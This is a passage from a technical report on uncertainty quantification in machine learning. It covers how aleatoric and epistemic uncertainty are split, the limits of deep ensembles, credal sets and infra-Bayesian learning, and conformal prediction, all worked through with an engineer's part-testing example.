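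Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) point out in *Position*, a paper on language-model agents, that researchers disagree about the last two rows. A learner in the third row has narrowed the possibilities to two, one in which the part certainly holds and one in which it certainly breaks. The formula gives this learner the maximum epistemic uncertainty. Researchers who count how many models remain plausible would call the learner's uncertainty almost minimal and would put the maximum in the bottom row. A third group measures epistemic uncertainty by distance from the training data, and could not rate either row without knowing what those data were.

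*JUCAL* treats this as a minor problem. It would count both rows as very uncertain and would not rank values above 0.28. It also warns against taking the third row literally when it comes from a neural network. Far from the training data, common networks extrapolate towards predictions of 0 or 1, so the members may all look certain even though the data have not ruled out 0.5.

### Where the models come from

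An ordinary trained network has one setting of its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) and gives one prediction, so there is nothing to average over. A *Bayesian neural network* starts with a prior over all possible weight settings and updates it on the training data to get a posterior. Nobody can compute the exact posterior for a large network, so engineers approximate it. *Variational inference* fits a simpler distribution to the posterior, and the *Laplace approximation* centres a bell curve on the most probable setting. They then draw several settings from the approximation and run the network once with each.

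A *deep ensemble* trains several networks on the same data from different random starting weights, which multiplies the computation needed for training and prediction by the number of networks. *Monte Carlo dropout* needs less computation because it trains only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on after training, runs the same input through the network many times and treats the varying outputs as predictions from different models. *Evidential* methods train a single network to output a distribution over probabilities in one run.

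Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared many such methods on the same tests in *probly*. They first used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each method, they removed the images with the most uncertain predictions and measured accuracy on the rest. A single ordinary network did about as well as most of the specialised methods. They then tested whether the epistemic estimates were higher for unfamiliar images, of textures and wild species, than for familiar ones. Deep ensembles clearly beat the single network on this second test. Evidential methods did poorly on both.

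In the benchmark's third test, choosing which examples to label next, total uncertainty was at least as good a guide as epistemic estimates. This test should favour epistemic estimates most, since they are supposed to show where more data would help. On two tabular datasets, most methods did no better than choosing at random. Ensembles did better on small photographs, mainly because averaging several networks improves predictions whichever examples they learn from. Hofman and colleagues suggest that the estimates may be at fault, rather than the idea of epistemic uncertainty.

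### A hidden bit that more data never reveals

Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the uncertainty that more data would remove. In a widely cited 2017 paper, Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal describe it as uncertainty "which can be explained away given enough data". Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a very small example to prove that this definition can contradict the entropy formula.

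1. Every input X is either 0 or 1. There is also a hidden bit J, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability.
2. At X = 0, the label is a fair coin flip unrelated to J. At X = 1, the label equals J.
3. All the training data come from X = 0, and the learner must predict a label at X = 1.
4. The learner can do no better than 0.5, so its total uncertainty is 1 bit. Someone who knew J would have no uncertainty at all, so the formula gives 0 bits of aleatoric uncertainty and 1 bit of epistemic uncertainty.
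5. Another million labels from X = 0 carry no information about J, so the epistemic term stays at 1 bit.
6. A single label from X = 1 reveals J and removes the whole bit.

All the uncertainty is epistemic under the formula, but none of it fits the definition of epistemic uncertainty, because no amount of further training data removes it. It doesn't fit the definition of aleatoric uncertainty either, since one observation eliminates it.

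The engineer who has tested only steel is in this position. Here X = 0 stands for steel parts, X = 1 for parts made of the new alloy, and J for whether the alloy turns brittle under load. One test on the alloy might show whether it does.

The example still holds when labels are noisy and some relevant data is available. Suppose the label at X = 1 matches J only 90% of the time. The epistemic term is then 0.53 bits, as in the ensemble whose members predict 0.9 and 0.1, and ten labels from X = 1 bring it below 0.01 bits on average. If only one training example in 10,000 comes from X = 1, ordinary data collection eventually reduces the term too, but slowly. By Young's bound, at least a quarter of the 0.53 bits remains after 7,800 examples.

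Young concludes that reducibility is a relation between an uncertainty and a way of getting data. This leads to a three-way division.

| Kind of uncertainty | What would remove it | Engineer's example |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatoric | Nothing: it remains even for someone who knows the hidden factor | Random scatter among parts from one process |
| Sample-reducible epistemic | More data from the same source | The failure rate of steel parts after ten tests on steel |
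| Mechanism-reducible epistemic | Data from a different source | Whether the alloy turns brittle, after tests on steel only |

If a system reports only one number for epistemic uncertainty, the engineer cannot tell from it whether to collect more data or different data. The table has no row for the stress calculation because settling it requires computation, not new data.

More data can even raise the epistemic term. Suppose J and the label are independent fair bits, and a sensor shows only whether they differ. Before the reading, knowing J would not help to predict the label, so the formula counts the label's 1 bit of entropy as aleatoric. After the reading, J determines the label, so the same bit counts as epistemic and the total is unchanged. In a curve-fitting simulation, Young also found that the epistemic term at a point outside the training range rose by a quarter as the number of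 observations inside the range went from 2 to 32. A rise in the epistemic term is therefore not always a sign of growing ignorance. Even when that term rises, new evidence never raises a coherent reasoner's total entropy on average.

The usual definition also fails for a network's weights. As *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) explains, a network with more weights than it needs can compute the same function in many ways, so uncertainty about its weights persists even with infinite data. This matters less to the engineer, because these weight settings all make the same predictions.

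### What ensemble disagreement measures

Young's other main results concern the disagreement between models, which engineers use to estimate the epistemic term. In the example with 90% reliable labels, half the models in a faithful ensemble would predict 0.9 and half would predict 0.1, and their disagreement would correctly give 0.53 bits. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks with the usual logarithmic penalty. Since J was equally likely to be 0 or 1, predicting 0.5 minimized the expected penalty, and all the networks converged on it. Their disagreement fell from 0.33 bits after 10 training steps to 0.0005 after 30,000, while the true value stayed at 0.53. Better training thus made the estimate worse, because it attributed the uncertainty about J almost entirely to noise.

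That result applies to networks trained across many versions of a problem, for which there is a single best prediction. A deep ensemble usually trains on one fixed dataset with more weights than data points. Young analyses a simple linear model of this kind with 60 weights and 20 observations. The observations constrain the weights in 20 directions and leave the other 40 unconstrained, so each member keeps its random starting values along those 40. The variance of the members' predictions is therefore proportional to α², where α is the spread of the starting weights. If the engineer's prior gives the true weights a spread of τ, the correct variance is proportional to τ², and the ensemble's variance is off by a factor of (α/τ)². Doubling the starting spread quadruples the reported epistemic uncertainty, even if the data and the prior stay the same.

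In the linear model, however, this factor is the same for every input, so the ensemble still ranks inputs correctly. This may partly explain why deep ensembles did well at recognising unfamiliar images in Hofman and colleagues' benchmark, because that benchmark scored only the ranking. Young also notes that ensemble members can be true samples from the posterior if engineers draw the starting weights from the prior and adapt the training procedure accordingly. Most practical ensembles fall between Young's two cases, and neither formula gives their exact error.

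Researchers have found signs of collapse in networks used in practice. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined graph neural networks, which process data whose items are linked. The members of each ensemble had different weights but computed nearly the same function, even on shifted data where their errors grew. Combining them improved the logarithmic score on the shifted data by less than 3%. On one dataset, a Bayesian model with much higher epistemic uncertainty scored better, so the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty was too low.

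Ensemble members can also share blind spots. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) studied ensembles of world models, which predict how an environment will change. Its explanation of their limits depends on the members sharing one frozen encoder, the component that converts raw input into features. If that encoder discards a detail, no member can use it, and the members may agree only because they all lack it.

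*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) divides the epistemic uncertainty of language models into a "visible" part, which appears as disagreement between ensemble members, and an "invisible" remainder. The visible part shrinks slowly as models grow. It is proportional to N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20, so a model ten times as large has 17% to 37% less of it. The invisible part shrinks faster, so a larger share of the epistemic uncertainty is visible in ensembles of larger models.

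A standard deep ensemble does not capture how its predictions would vary if its members had trained on a different sample of test records. The members all train on the same sample, so their disagreement reflects only the starting weights and other random choices in training. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) explain this in *Position*, a paper on the incompleteness of epistemic estimates. To measure the missing variation, they generated 20 datasets from a known process and trained 10 networks on each. Predictions varied more across these networks than within an ordinary ensemble of 10. Other methods also gave estimates that were too low, including ensembles whose members train on random resamples of the data. A Bayesian might object that a posterior should reflect only the data in hand, but Young's linear example shows that a deep ensemble does not compute that posterior either.

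### Errors counted as noise

Disagreement also fails to reveal any mistake that all the members make. Suppose each member predicts the average strength of a part and the scatter around it. The true scatter has a standard deviation of 3 megapascals, and every member overestimates the average by 4. The variance that best fits the records is then the true variance plus the squared error, 9 + 16 = 25, so every member predicts a standard deviation of 5. Since the members agree, the engineer would conclude that the parts vary a lot and that further study is pointless, even though a better formula would remove most of the apparent variance.

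Jiménez and colleagues produced this failure with a deep ensemble on artificial data. The true curve swung rapidly with almost no noise on the left of the graph, and was smooth but noisy on the right. Regularisation, a standard constraint that discourages complicated fits, kept the networks from following the swings. The ensemble therefore assigned the left side substantial aleatoric uncertainty and little epistemic uncertainty, the reverse of the truth.

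The definition of "aleatoric" partly determines whether it covers such an error. Kirchhof and colleagues give the example of fitting a straight line to curved data. Some researchers define aleatoric uncertainty as whatever the best model of the chosen type cannot remove, which includes the misfit. Others restrict it to what no model of any type could remove, which makes the misfit epistemic. *JUCAL* replies that the two definitions agree if the model is flexible enough, because large neural networks can approximate practically any function.

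That reply works for a straight line but not for the regularised ensemble. Jiménez and colleagues point out that the bias can occur even when the network can represent the correct function, because learning from limited data requires some preference among functions. The resulting error comes from uncertainty about the general rule, which in this report's terms is inductive, but the decomposition labels it as noise. They recommend checking for bias separately, for example on data kept out of training, and treating epistemic estimates as lower bounds.

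### Why the two numbers often move together

Aleatoric and epistemic estimates seem to measure much the same thing in practice, since an input rarely scores high on one and low on the other. Kirchhof and colleagues cite experiments in which the rank correlation between the two was between 0.8 and 0.999 across a wide range of methods. The aleatoric estimates detected unfamiliar images about as well as the epistemic ones, and the epistemic estimates predicted disagreement among human labellers about as well as the aleatoric ones.

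*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), which reports those experiments, also examined how much of this correlation was unavoidable. When a ground-truth value replaced each method's aleatoric estimate on ImageNet, its correlation with the epistemic estimates was still as high as 0.45. Some overlap therefore seems to come from the images themselves, but much less than the methods showed. The paper suggests that the entropy formula may add to the correlation because it computes both numbers from the same outputs. Measuring the two parts at different places in the network gave less correlated estimates that still performed reasonably well. The epistemic estimate was the distance from the training examples in the network's internal features, and the aleatoric estimate came from the ordinary output probabilities.

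Better measurement cannot completely separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, because uncertainty about a probability is also uncertainty about the amount of noise. In the ensemble with predictions of 0.9 and 0.1, each prediction implies 0.47 bits of noise, but if the true probability is 0.5, the noise is 1 bit. The aleatoric term averages the members' noise estimates, which may all be wrong when epistemic uncertainty is large.

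The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is even harder to draw in conversation. Kirchhof and colleagues imagine a user who asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out without naming a country. Knowing more about films would not settle which date is meant, so the uncertainty looks aleatoric. But the chatbot can reduce the uncertainty by asking which country the user means, which makes it epistemic. If the user doesn't know, it becomes aleatoric again. The engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen argued in 2009 that modellers use the labels only to mark which uncertainties they intend to reduce. Kirchhof and colleagues still think the terms are useful for training models and choosing data, as long as authors define them.

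### Uncertainty as expected loss

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes replacing both terms. It shows that researchers use "aleatoric" for at least four quantities: the entropy of the process that produced the training data, the entropy of the data used for evaluation, the average entropy of the current models' predictions, and the entropy that would remain after training on unlimited data. These are equal only in special cases.

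Their alternative builds on their measure of uncertainty as the loss expected from the best available action, written h here. The reducible part is the amount by which unlimited further data would be expected to lower it:

reducible uncertainty = h(beliefs now) − E[h(beliefs after unlimited data)]

This quantity depends on the loss, the learning method and the policy for collecting data, so Young's example causes no contradiction. With the logarithmic penalty, the reducible uncertainty is 0 bits if the policy samples at X = 0 and 1 bit if it samples at X = 1.

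The choice of loss can matter just as much. Suppose that installing a part that breaks costs 1,000 dollars, scrapping a sound part costs 50, and the other outcomes cost nothing. An engineer with a credence of 0.5 that the part will hold should scrap it, at an expected loss of 25 dollars. Suppose further data would show whether the true chance is 0.9 or 0.1, which are equally likely. At 0.9 the engineer should still scrap the part, because the expected loss is 45 dollars, compared with 100 for installing it. At 0.1 the engineer should also scrap it, at an expected loss of 5 dollars. The average expected loss with the data is still 25 dollars, so none of the uncertainty is reducible for this decision, although the entropy formula counts 0.53 bits as reducible.

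If scrapping a sound part costs 200 dollars instead, the expected loss before further data is 100 dollars. After further data, it would be 100 dollars if the probability that the part is sound is 0.9, since the engineer would install the part at this new cost, and 20 dollars if the probability is 0.1. These average 60 dollars, so 40 dollars of the uncertainty is reducible.

The entropy formula only estimates the reducible part, and the estimate can be far off. Suppose a learner has no data and gives equal weight to every success rate from 0 to 1. As the table showed, the formula puts its epistemic uncertainty at 0.28 bits. If the true rate is 0.99, unlimited data would reduce the entropy of its prediction from 1 bit to 0.08, a drop of 0.92. If the true rate is 0.5, the entropy would not drop. The figure of 0.28 is correct as an average over the learner's prior but is far from the actual drop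 in either case. The paper's simulations produced errors of this kind even with exact Bayesian updating, so better approximations to the posterior would not have prevented them. The errors arose because a learner with little data cannot accurately predict what further data will show.

Engineers cannot calculate uncertainty directly from the new definition either, because nobody can collect unlimited data. The paper recommends estimating how much a particular, finite batch of data would help. This estimate still comes from the model's own beliefs, which may be wrong, so the paper says predictions must also be checked against outside evidence.

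### Relative reducibility and joint calibration

Defenders of the split can accept Young's example and keep the terms. If "reducible" means reducible by data from some source, the hidden bit is epistemic and the contradiction disappears. Young replies that this concedes the main point, since the engineer then has to say which data. Young also argues that common practice still assumes data from the original source. Researchers often validate an epistemic estimate by showing that it shrinks as the training set grows, and at least one widely used method builds that shrinkage into its formula.

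*JUCAL* makes the relative reading explicit by making the distinction depend on what counts as one training observation. For example, a hospital may have records of patients measured repeatedly over time. If each patient is one observation, extra measurements of the same patient are additional features, and the uncertainty they remove is aleatoric. If each measurement is one observation, the same uncertainty is epistemic. Once that choice is fixed, more observations should reduce the epistemic part and leave the true aleatoric part unchanged, but new features often increase the epistemic part because the model has to learn how they affect the outcome.

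The first of these predictions was tested on six collections of texts by comparing models trained on a tenth of the data with models trained on all of it. With more data, the estimated epistemic uncertainty fell on all six collections for ensembles of 50 models, and on five of the six for ensembles of five. The aleatoric estimates showed no consistent decrease. This is good evidence that the split can guide an engineer who plans to collect more of the same data. It does not answer Young's objection, because all the data came from the same sources, so the test could not detect uncertainty that only another source would remove.

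*JUCAL* also gives a method for correcting the balance between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. The usual method of calibrating an ensemble averages the members' predictions and then moves the average towards or away from even odds, which treats both kinds of uncertainty alike. *JUCAL* uses two constants. It divides every member's log-odds by c₁, which mainly adjusts the aleatoric part, and multiplies each member's distance from the average log-odds by c₂, which mainly adjusts the epistemic part. An algorithm tries many pairs of constants and keeps the one with the best logarithmic score on data held out from training.

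Suppose both members of an ensemble predict 0.75 for one part, but predict 0.9 and 0.6 for another. The average is 0.75 for each part, so the usual method must give both the same corrected probability. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2, *JUCAL* leaves the first part at 0.75 but spreads the second pair to 0.96 and 0.38, which lowers their average to 0.67. It can make the ensemble less confident where the members disagree without changing predictions on which they agree.

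The method was tested on twelve text-classification datasets, the full and reduced versions of the six collections. It improved the logarithmic score by up to 15% over the best existing calibration methods. On most datasets, a corrected ensemble of five models did better than a conventionally calibrated ensemble of 50, with about a tenth of the computation. But because the method multiplies the disagreement between models, it cannot restore uncertainty to an ensemble whose disagreement has collapsed to zero. The held-out data also normally come from the same source as the training data. In Young's example, they would all come from X = 0 and would not show how uncertain to be at X = 1.

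A better score also does not prove that the split is correct, because different splits can produce the same overall prediction. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) states a condition under which the aleatoric estimate is correct on average. If a model reports an even chance that the true probability is 0.9 or 0.1, *higher-order calibration* requires that half of the inputs with that report have a true probability of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. Every other report the model makes must match its inputs in the same way.

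One label per input is not enough to show whether this is so. About half of the labels will be positive whether the true probability is 0.9 for half of the inputs and 0.1 for the rest, or 0.5 for all of them. With two independent labels per input, the pairs will match about 82% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second. Hofman and colleagues evaluate some methods on datasets that allow such comparisons, because several people labelled each item. An engineer whose test destroys the part gets only one label for it. Testing a second part from the same batch is close to repeating the test only if the two parts are alike in every respect that affects their strength.

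## Views that replace the single probability with sets or guarantees

A Bayesian learner whose hypothesis class leaves out the true process (*misspecification*) can become almost certain of something false. Some researchers therefore replace the single distribution with a set of distributions. Others give each prediction a guarantee that holds even if the model is wrong.

### Growing confident in a wrong model

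Suppose a learner is sure that a coin's probability of landing heads is either 0.4 or 0.7, and gives each a credence of 0.5, but the coin is fair. A head followed by a tail has a probability of 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 under the first hypothesis and 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 under the second, so each head-tail pair multiplies the odds in favour of 0.4 by 8/7. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, the odds are (8/7)⁵⁰, or about 794 to 1, and the learner's credence in 0.4 is 0.999. It will now sell a ticket that pays 100 dollars on heads for about 40 dollars, and lose 10 dollars on average each time.

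The learner settles on 0.4 because that hypothesis has the better average logarithmic score on a fair coin. If the true bias were about 0.553, the two hypotheses would score equally well, and the learner would swing forever between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other.

The error doesn't show up in the posterior, which only compares the two hypotheses with each other. A separate check against the data would eventually reveal it. In 1,000 tosses, a coin with a bias of 0.4 should land heads about 400 times, and 500 heads is more than six standard deviations above that.

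A larger hypothesis class can fail too. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, considers a learner that allows every possible coin bias and sees one head, then two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. At the end of each run, the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the outcome of that run, which will not appear in the next one. It favours the wrong outcome for roughly the first third of every run, and the runs keep getting longer.

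Bayesians can fix the coin example by giving the learner hypotheses that include patterns. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on the theory of learning agents, argues in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) that this fix cannot work for an agent in the real world. The agent's hypotheses must take little computation, but the world contains the agent itself and others at least as complex. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him, and Bob predicts Alice by simulating her, neither simulation finishes.

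Learning theorists usually handle misspecification with *agnostic* guarantees, under which the learner does nearly as well as the best strategy in some fixed class. Kosoy and Pathak (2026) point out in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* that such guarantees are hard to get once the learner has to act and not just predict. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, these guarantees usually require an infeasible amount of data.

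### Credal sets and the worst case

A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that is closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members). It can represent what the economist Frank Knight described in 1921 as unmeasurable uncertainty, where a reasoner has no grounds for choosing one distribution over another. The *lower expectation* of a quantity is its smallest expected value under any distribution in the set, and the *upper expectation* is its largest:

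lower E[f] = min E_P[f], upper E[f] = max E_P[f], over all P in the set

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described an urn with 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The credal set contains every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3. A ticket that pays 90 dollars then has these expected values:

| Ticket pays if the ball is | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
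|---|---|---|
| Red | $30 | $30 |
| Black | $0 | $60 |
| Red or yellow | $30 | $90 |
| Black or yellow | $60 | $60 |

The set alone does not rank red against black, since black is better under some distributions and worse under others. An agent that chooses the action with the highest lower expectation prefers red to black, and prefers "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Many people choose the same way. No single distribution supports both choices, because the second pair of tickets only adds yellow to each ticket in the first. The choices therefore violate Savage's sure-thing principle.

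Defenders of the worst-case rule think the principle is at fault. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler weakened the usual axioms for preferences and added one stating that an agent never dislikes hedging between two acts it values equally. They proved that any agent who satisfies these axioms ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some set of probability distributions.

### Infra-Bayesianism

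Kosoy and Alexander Appel have developed the worst-case rule into a theory of learning called *infra-Bayesianism*. An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over outcomes for each action, while an infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a credal set, so it can describe part of the world without specifying the rest. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) gives the example of a household robot that can predict objects fairly well with fixed distributions but people only with sets of distributions. The engineer's hypothesis might be that steel parts hold with probability 0.8 and alloy parts with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9.

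This makes it easier for the hypothesis class to contain a true hypothesis. "The chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.7" is true of the fair coin, although both of the learner's original hypotheses were false.

Gelb illustrates the difference with a betting game. Omega, an expert predictor, has two questions, each equally likely to have the answer yes or no. Omega picks one question and offers a bet on it that gains 1.10 dollars if the bettor is right and loses 1 dollar otherwise. Bob, a Bayesian, assumes that how he would bet affects neither which question he gets nor its answer. He is then at least 50% sure of one answer, so he expects to gain at least 5 cents and always bets. But Omega foresees his bets and picks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so he loses 0.75 − 0.25 × 1.10 = 0.475 dollars per round on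 average. Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, considers every way in which Omega might choose questions. Under the worst of these, any bet loses money on average, so she declines. Bob could also avoid the loss by dropping his assumption, but he would first have to think of the right alternative.

#### Updating without abandoning the plan

A worst-case agent that conditionalises each distribution in its set separately can go against its earlier plan. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (Diffractor and Kosoy, 2020) shows this with a fair coin. The agent sees the toss and then says "heads" or "tails". It is in one of two environments, COPY or REVERSE HEADS, and has no probabilities for them. In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails"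 and 0 for saying "heads".

Saying "tails" after tails is clearly right, since it helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. The table shows the agent's options if the coin lands heads. In each sum, the first number is the expected reward from the heads branch and the second is the expected reward from the tails branch.

| Said after heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
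| "Heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the agent would therefore plan to say "tails" if the coin lands heads. If it does land heads, conditionalising discards the second number in each sum. Both answers then have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow the plan.

The infra-Bayesian agent keeps the second number. It stores each possibility as a pair (m, b), where m is a scaled probability distribution and b is an *offset*. The pair's value for a reward f is the total of f weighted by m, plus b. When an observation rules out some histories, the agent removes them from m and adds the reward it would have expected in them to b. It then rescales all the pairs together, which does not affect its choices. The worst cases stay at 0.25 and 0.5, so the agent says "tails" as planned. With only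 one pair, this procedure reduces to ordinary conditionalising.

The drawback of this consistency is that the offset depends on the agent's rewards, so two agents with the same evidence but different goals can update differently. An engineer who only wants to know how likely the part is to hold, and has no decision in mind, would have to say which reward the assistant should use.

#### What infra-Bayesian agents can learn

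The main theorems concern repeated choices among actions. An adversary picks a hypothesis from the class without telling the learner. In each round, the learner chooses an action, the adversary picks any distribution that the hypothesis allows for that action, and the learner sees an outcome drawn from that distribution. *Regret* is the total reward the learner would be guaranteed if it knew the hypothesis, minus the total reward it actually gets.

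Appel and Kosoy prove that when the hypotheses have a certain linear form, regret over T rounds grows only about as fast as √T, so the average shortfall per round roughly halves each time the number of rounds quadruples. They also prove a bound of about √T for reinforcement learning in environments with a limited number of states, but their algorithm is not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak give a polynomial-time algorithm for a narrower linear class, and its regret still grows about as fast as √T, the best possible rate. They also prove that several slightly broader problems are NP-hard, so those almost certainly have no efficient algorithm.

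In a simpler, slower version of Kosoy and Pathak's algorithm, the learner starts with too small a guess at the set of average outcomes the adversary can produce. It then spends a block of rounds playing the action with the best worst case under that guess. If the block's average outcome falls outside the guess, the learner enlarges the guess to include it. The learner may never discover everything the adversary could do, but possibilities the adversary never uses don't reduce the learner's reward.

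These guarantees still require at least one hypothesis in the class to be true, meaning that its credal sets always contain the actual distribution. They also measure the learner only against a guaranteed minimum, which may be far below what the best action would earn.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent and tested it on two slot-machine arms. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7, and the other paid 1 with probability 0.3. In "risky" worlds, the better arm also had a chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was better but none to whether the world was risky.

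| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, prior of 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that a bad prior caused, but had no advantage over a Bayesian agent with a good prior. In the mostly safe worlds, its median regret equaled the loss from pulling the worse arm 99 times.

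### Credal and random-set networks

Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (*Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, 2025) propose that neural networks should output sets of distributions too. They accept that a Bayesian can use a prior over priors to distinguish weak evidence from none, but think this requires too much computation for large problems.

The simplest of their methods, the *credal wrapper*, takes the lowest and highest probability that any member of an ensemble gives to each class. Members that predict 0.9 and 0.1 give an interval from 0.1 to 0.9. But the wrapper inherits the ensemble's faults. If the members all converge on 0.5, the interval shrinks to a point. *Credal deep ensembles* instead train each member to output a lower and an upper probability.

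*Random-set networks* assign probability to sets of classes. In an example from a CSET brief on AI risk, someone has seen three of a die's six sides, one with a star and two blank. A random set gives 1/6 to "star", 2/6 to "blank" and the remaining 3/6 to "star or blank", without dividing it between the two. The *belief* in a star counts only the sides that must be stars (1/6), and its *plausibility* counts every side that could be one (4/6). If the system has to give a single number, it can split the undivided share equally and answer 1/6 + 3/12, or 5/12.

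Ten classes can form 1,013 sets with at least two members, and each extra class roughly doubles that number. The network described in Manchingal's thesis, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), therefore uses a small number of useful sets, for example 20, selected before training. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) describes an extension to language models that predicts over sets of possible next tokens (words or parts of words).

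Manchingal and colleagues report that four such networks beat Bayesian networks, ensembles and an ordinary network at separating familiar from unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The four networks also had high accuracy and low calibration error. Given a difficult photograph of a pelican, the ordinary network wrongly answered "jeweler's loupe" with 87% confidence. A random-set network also got it wrong, answering "walking stick", but its confidence of 4% would have warned a user.

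Other results are less consistent. In *Credal Graph Neural Networks* (2025), a credal method was the best at detecting unfamiliar items in networks where linked items tend to differ, but an ordinary ensemble beat it by a few percentage points where linked items tend to be alike. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) compared two ways of building credal sets from the same ensemble. One detected unfamiliar images better on every benchmark, but the two had identical accuracy and calibration error because they used the same average prediction. A method's better detection is therefore not evidence that its forecasts are better.

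Researchers also disagree about whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a fair test. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) reports the highest AUROC among the methods it compared, but acknowledges the objection that a model's uncertainty about an image's label differs from uncertainty about where the image came from. A blurred photograph of a familiar animal may have an uncertain label, and an unfamiliar object may be easy to classify. The method partly addresses this objection by comparing each new input directly with the training data and widening the credal set when they differ.

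Manchingal and colleagues concede that most of these networks cannot guarantee how often their sets will contain the truth. Combining the networks with conformal prediction can provide that guarantee.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, turns any model's predictions into sets that contain the truth at a chosen rate. The model can be badly misspecified. In the most common version, the engineer trains a model on some of the data and keeps n other examples for calibration. The model predicts each calibration example and receives a score for how wrong it was. For numerical predictions, the score can be the absolute error. For an error rate of α, the engineer takes the k-th smallest score as a threshold, where

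k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up to a whole number

The prediction set for a new case contains every answer whose score would not exceed the threshold.

Suppose a model predicts the load at which a part breaks, in kilonewtons, and its errors on 19 calibration parts, in order of size, are:

0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0, 1.3, 1.4, 1.8, 2.1, 2.3, 2.6, 2.9, 3.3, 3.5, 3.9, 4.2, 4.8, 5.2, 6.1, 9.4

For 90% coverage, k = 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest error is 6.1. If the model predicts 80 for a new part, the engineer reports an interval from 73.9 to 86.1.

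The proof requires only *exchangeability*, the assumption that every ordering of the 19 calibration parts and the new part is equally likely. The new part's error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 among the 20 errors. It is within the threshold if its rank is 18 or lower, which has probability 18/20, or 90%. Ties can only raise the coverage. A poor model has the same coverage but wider intervals, because the proof does not depend on the model's quality.

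For 95% coverage, k is 19 and the threshold is the largest error, 9.4. For 99%, k is 20, but there are only 19 errors, so the method can guarantee this coverage only with an interval that includes every possible load. A finite interval at 99% would need at least 99 calibration parts.

The same method works for classification. The score can be 1 minus the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. If the threshold is 0.8, the prediction set contains every class that the model assigns a probability of at least 0.2. The set may contain three classes for an ambiguous image and only one for a clear image.

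#### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over new parts, so it may not hold for each kind of part. Suppose 90% of the parts are steel and 10% are alloy. If the intervals contained the true load for 99% of the steel parts and only 9% of the alloy parts, the overall coverage would still be 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.09 = 90%. The engineer can calibrate steel and alloy separately, given enough tests of each. But Vovk, and later Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no method can give useful intervals and also guarantee coverage at every value of a continuous feature for every possible data source.

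The 90% is also an average over possible calibration samples. With only 19 parts, the engineer has about an 8% chance of drawing a sample whose threshold covers fewer than 80% of future parts. More calibration data makes such a sample less likely.

Exchangeability fails when the data source changes. If all 19 calibration parts were steel and the new part is alloy, nothing limits how often the interval will miss. If the engineer knows how the mix of parts has changed, weighting the calibration errors accordingly can restore the guarantee, but not for a material missing from the calibration sample. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed widening the intervals after each miss and narrowing them slightly after each success. This brings the long-run share of misses to the chosen rate even if an adversary picks the data. However, the method needs to observe the outcomes, and the first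 alloy parts may break before it adjusts.

Credal sets offer another way to handle data sources that change. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) uses several training sets to infer a credal set of possible data sources, and derives limits on a model's error when the actual source varies within that set. These limits do not apply to a source outside the set.

Manchingal and colleagues also object that conformal prediction mostly captures aleatoric uncertainty. More accurately, it does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, since the calibration errors include both random scatter and the model's mistakes. The engineer can learn from an interval of ±6.1 how far off the model tends to be, but not whether further testing would help.

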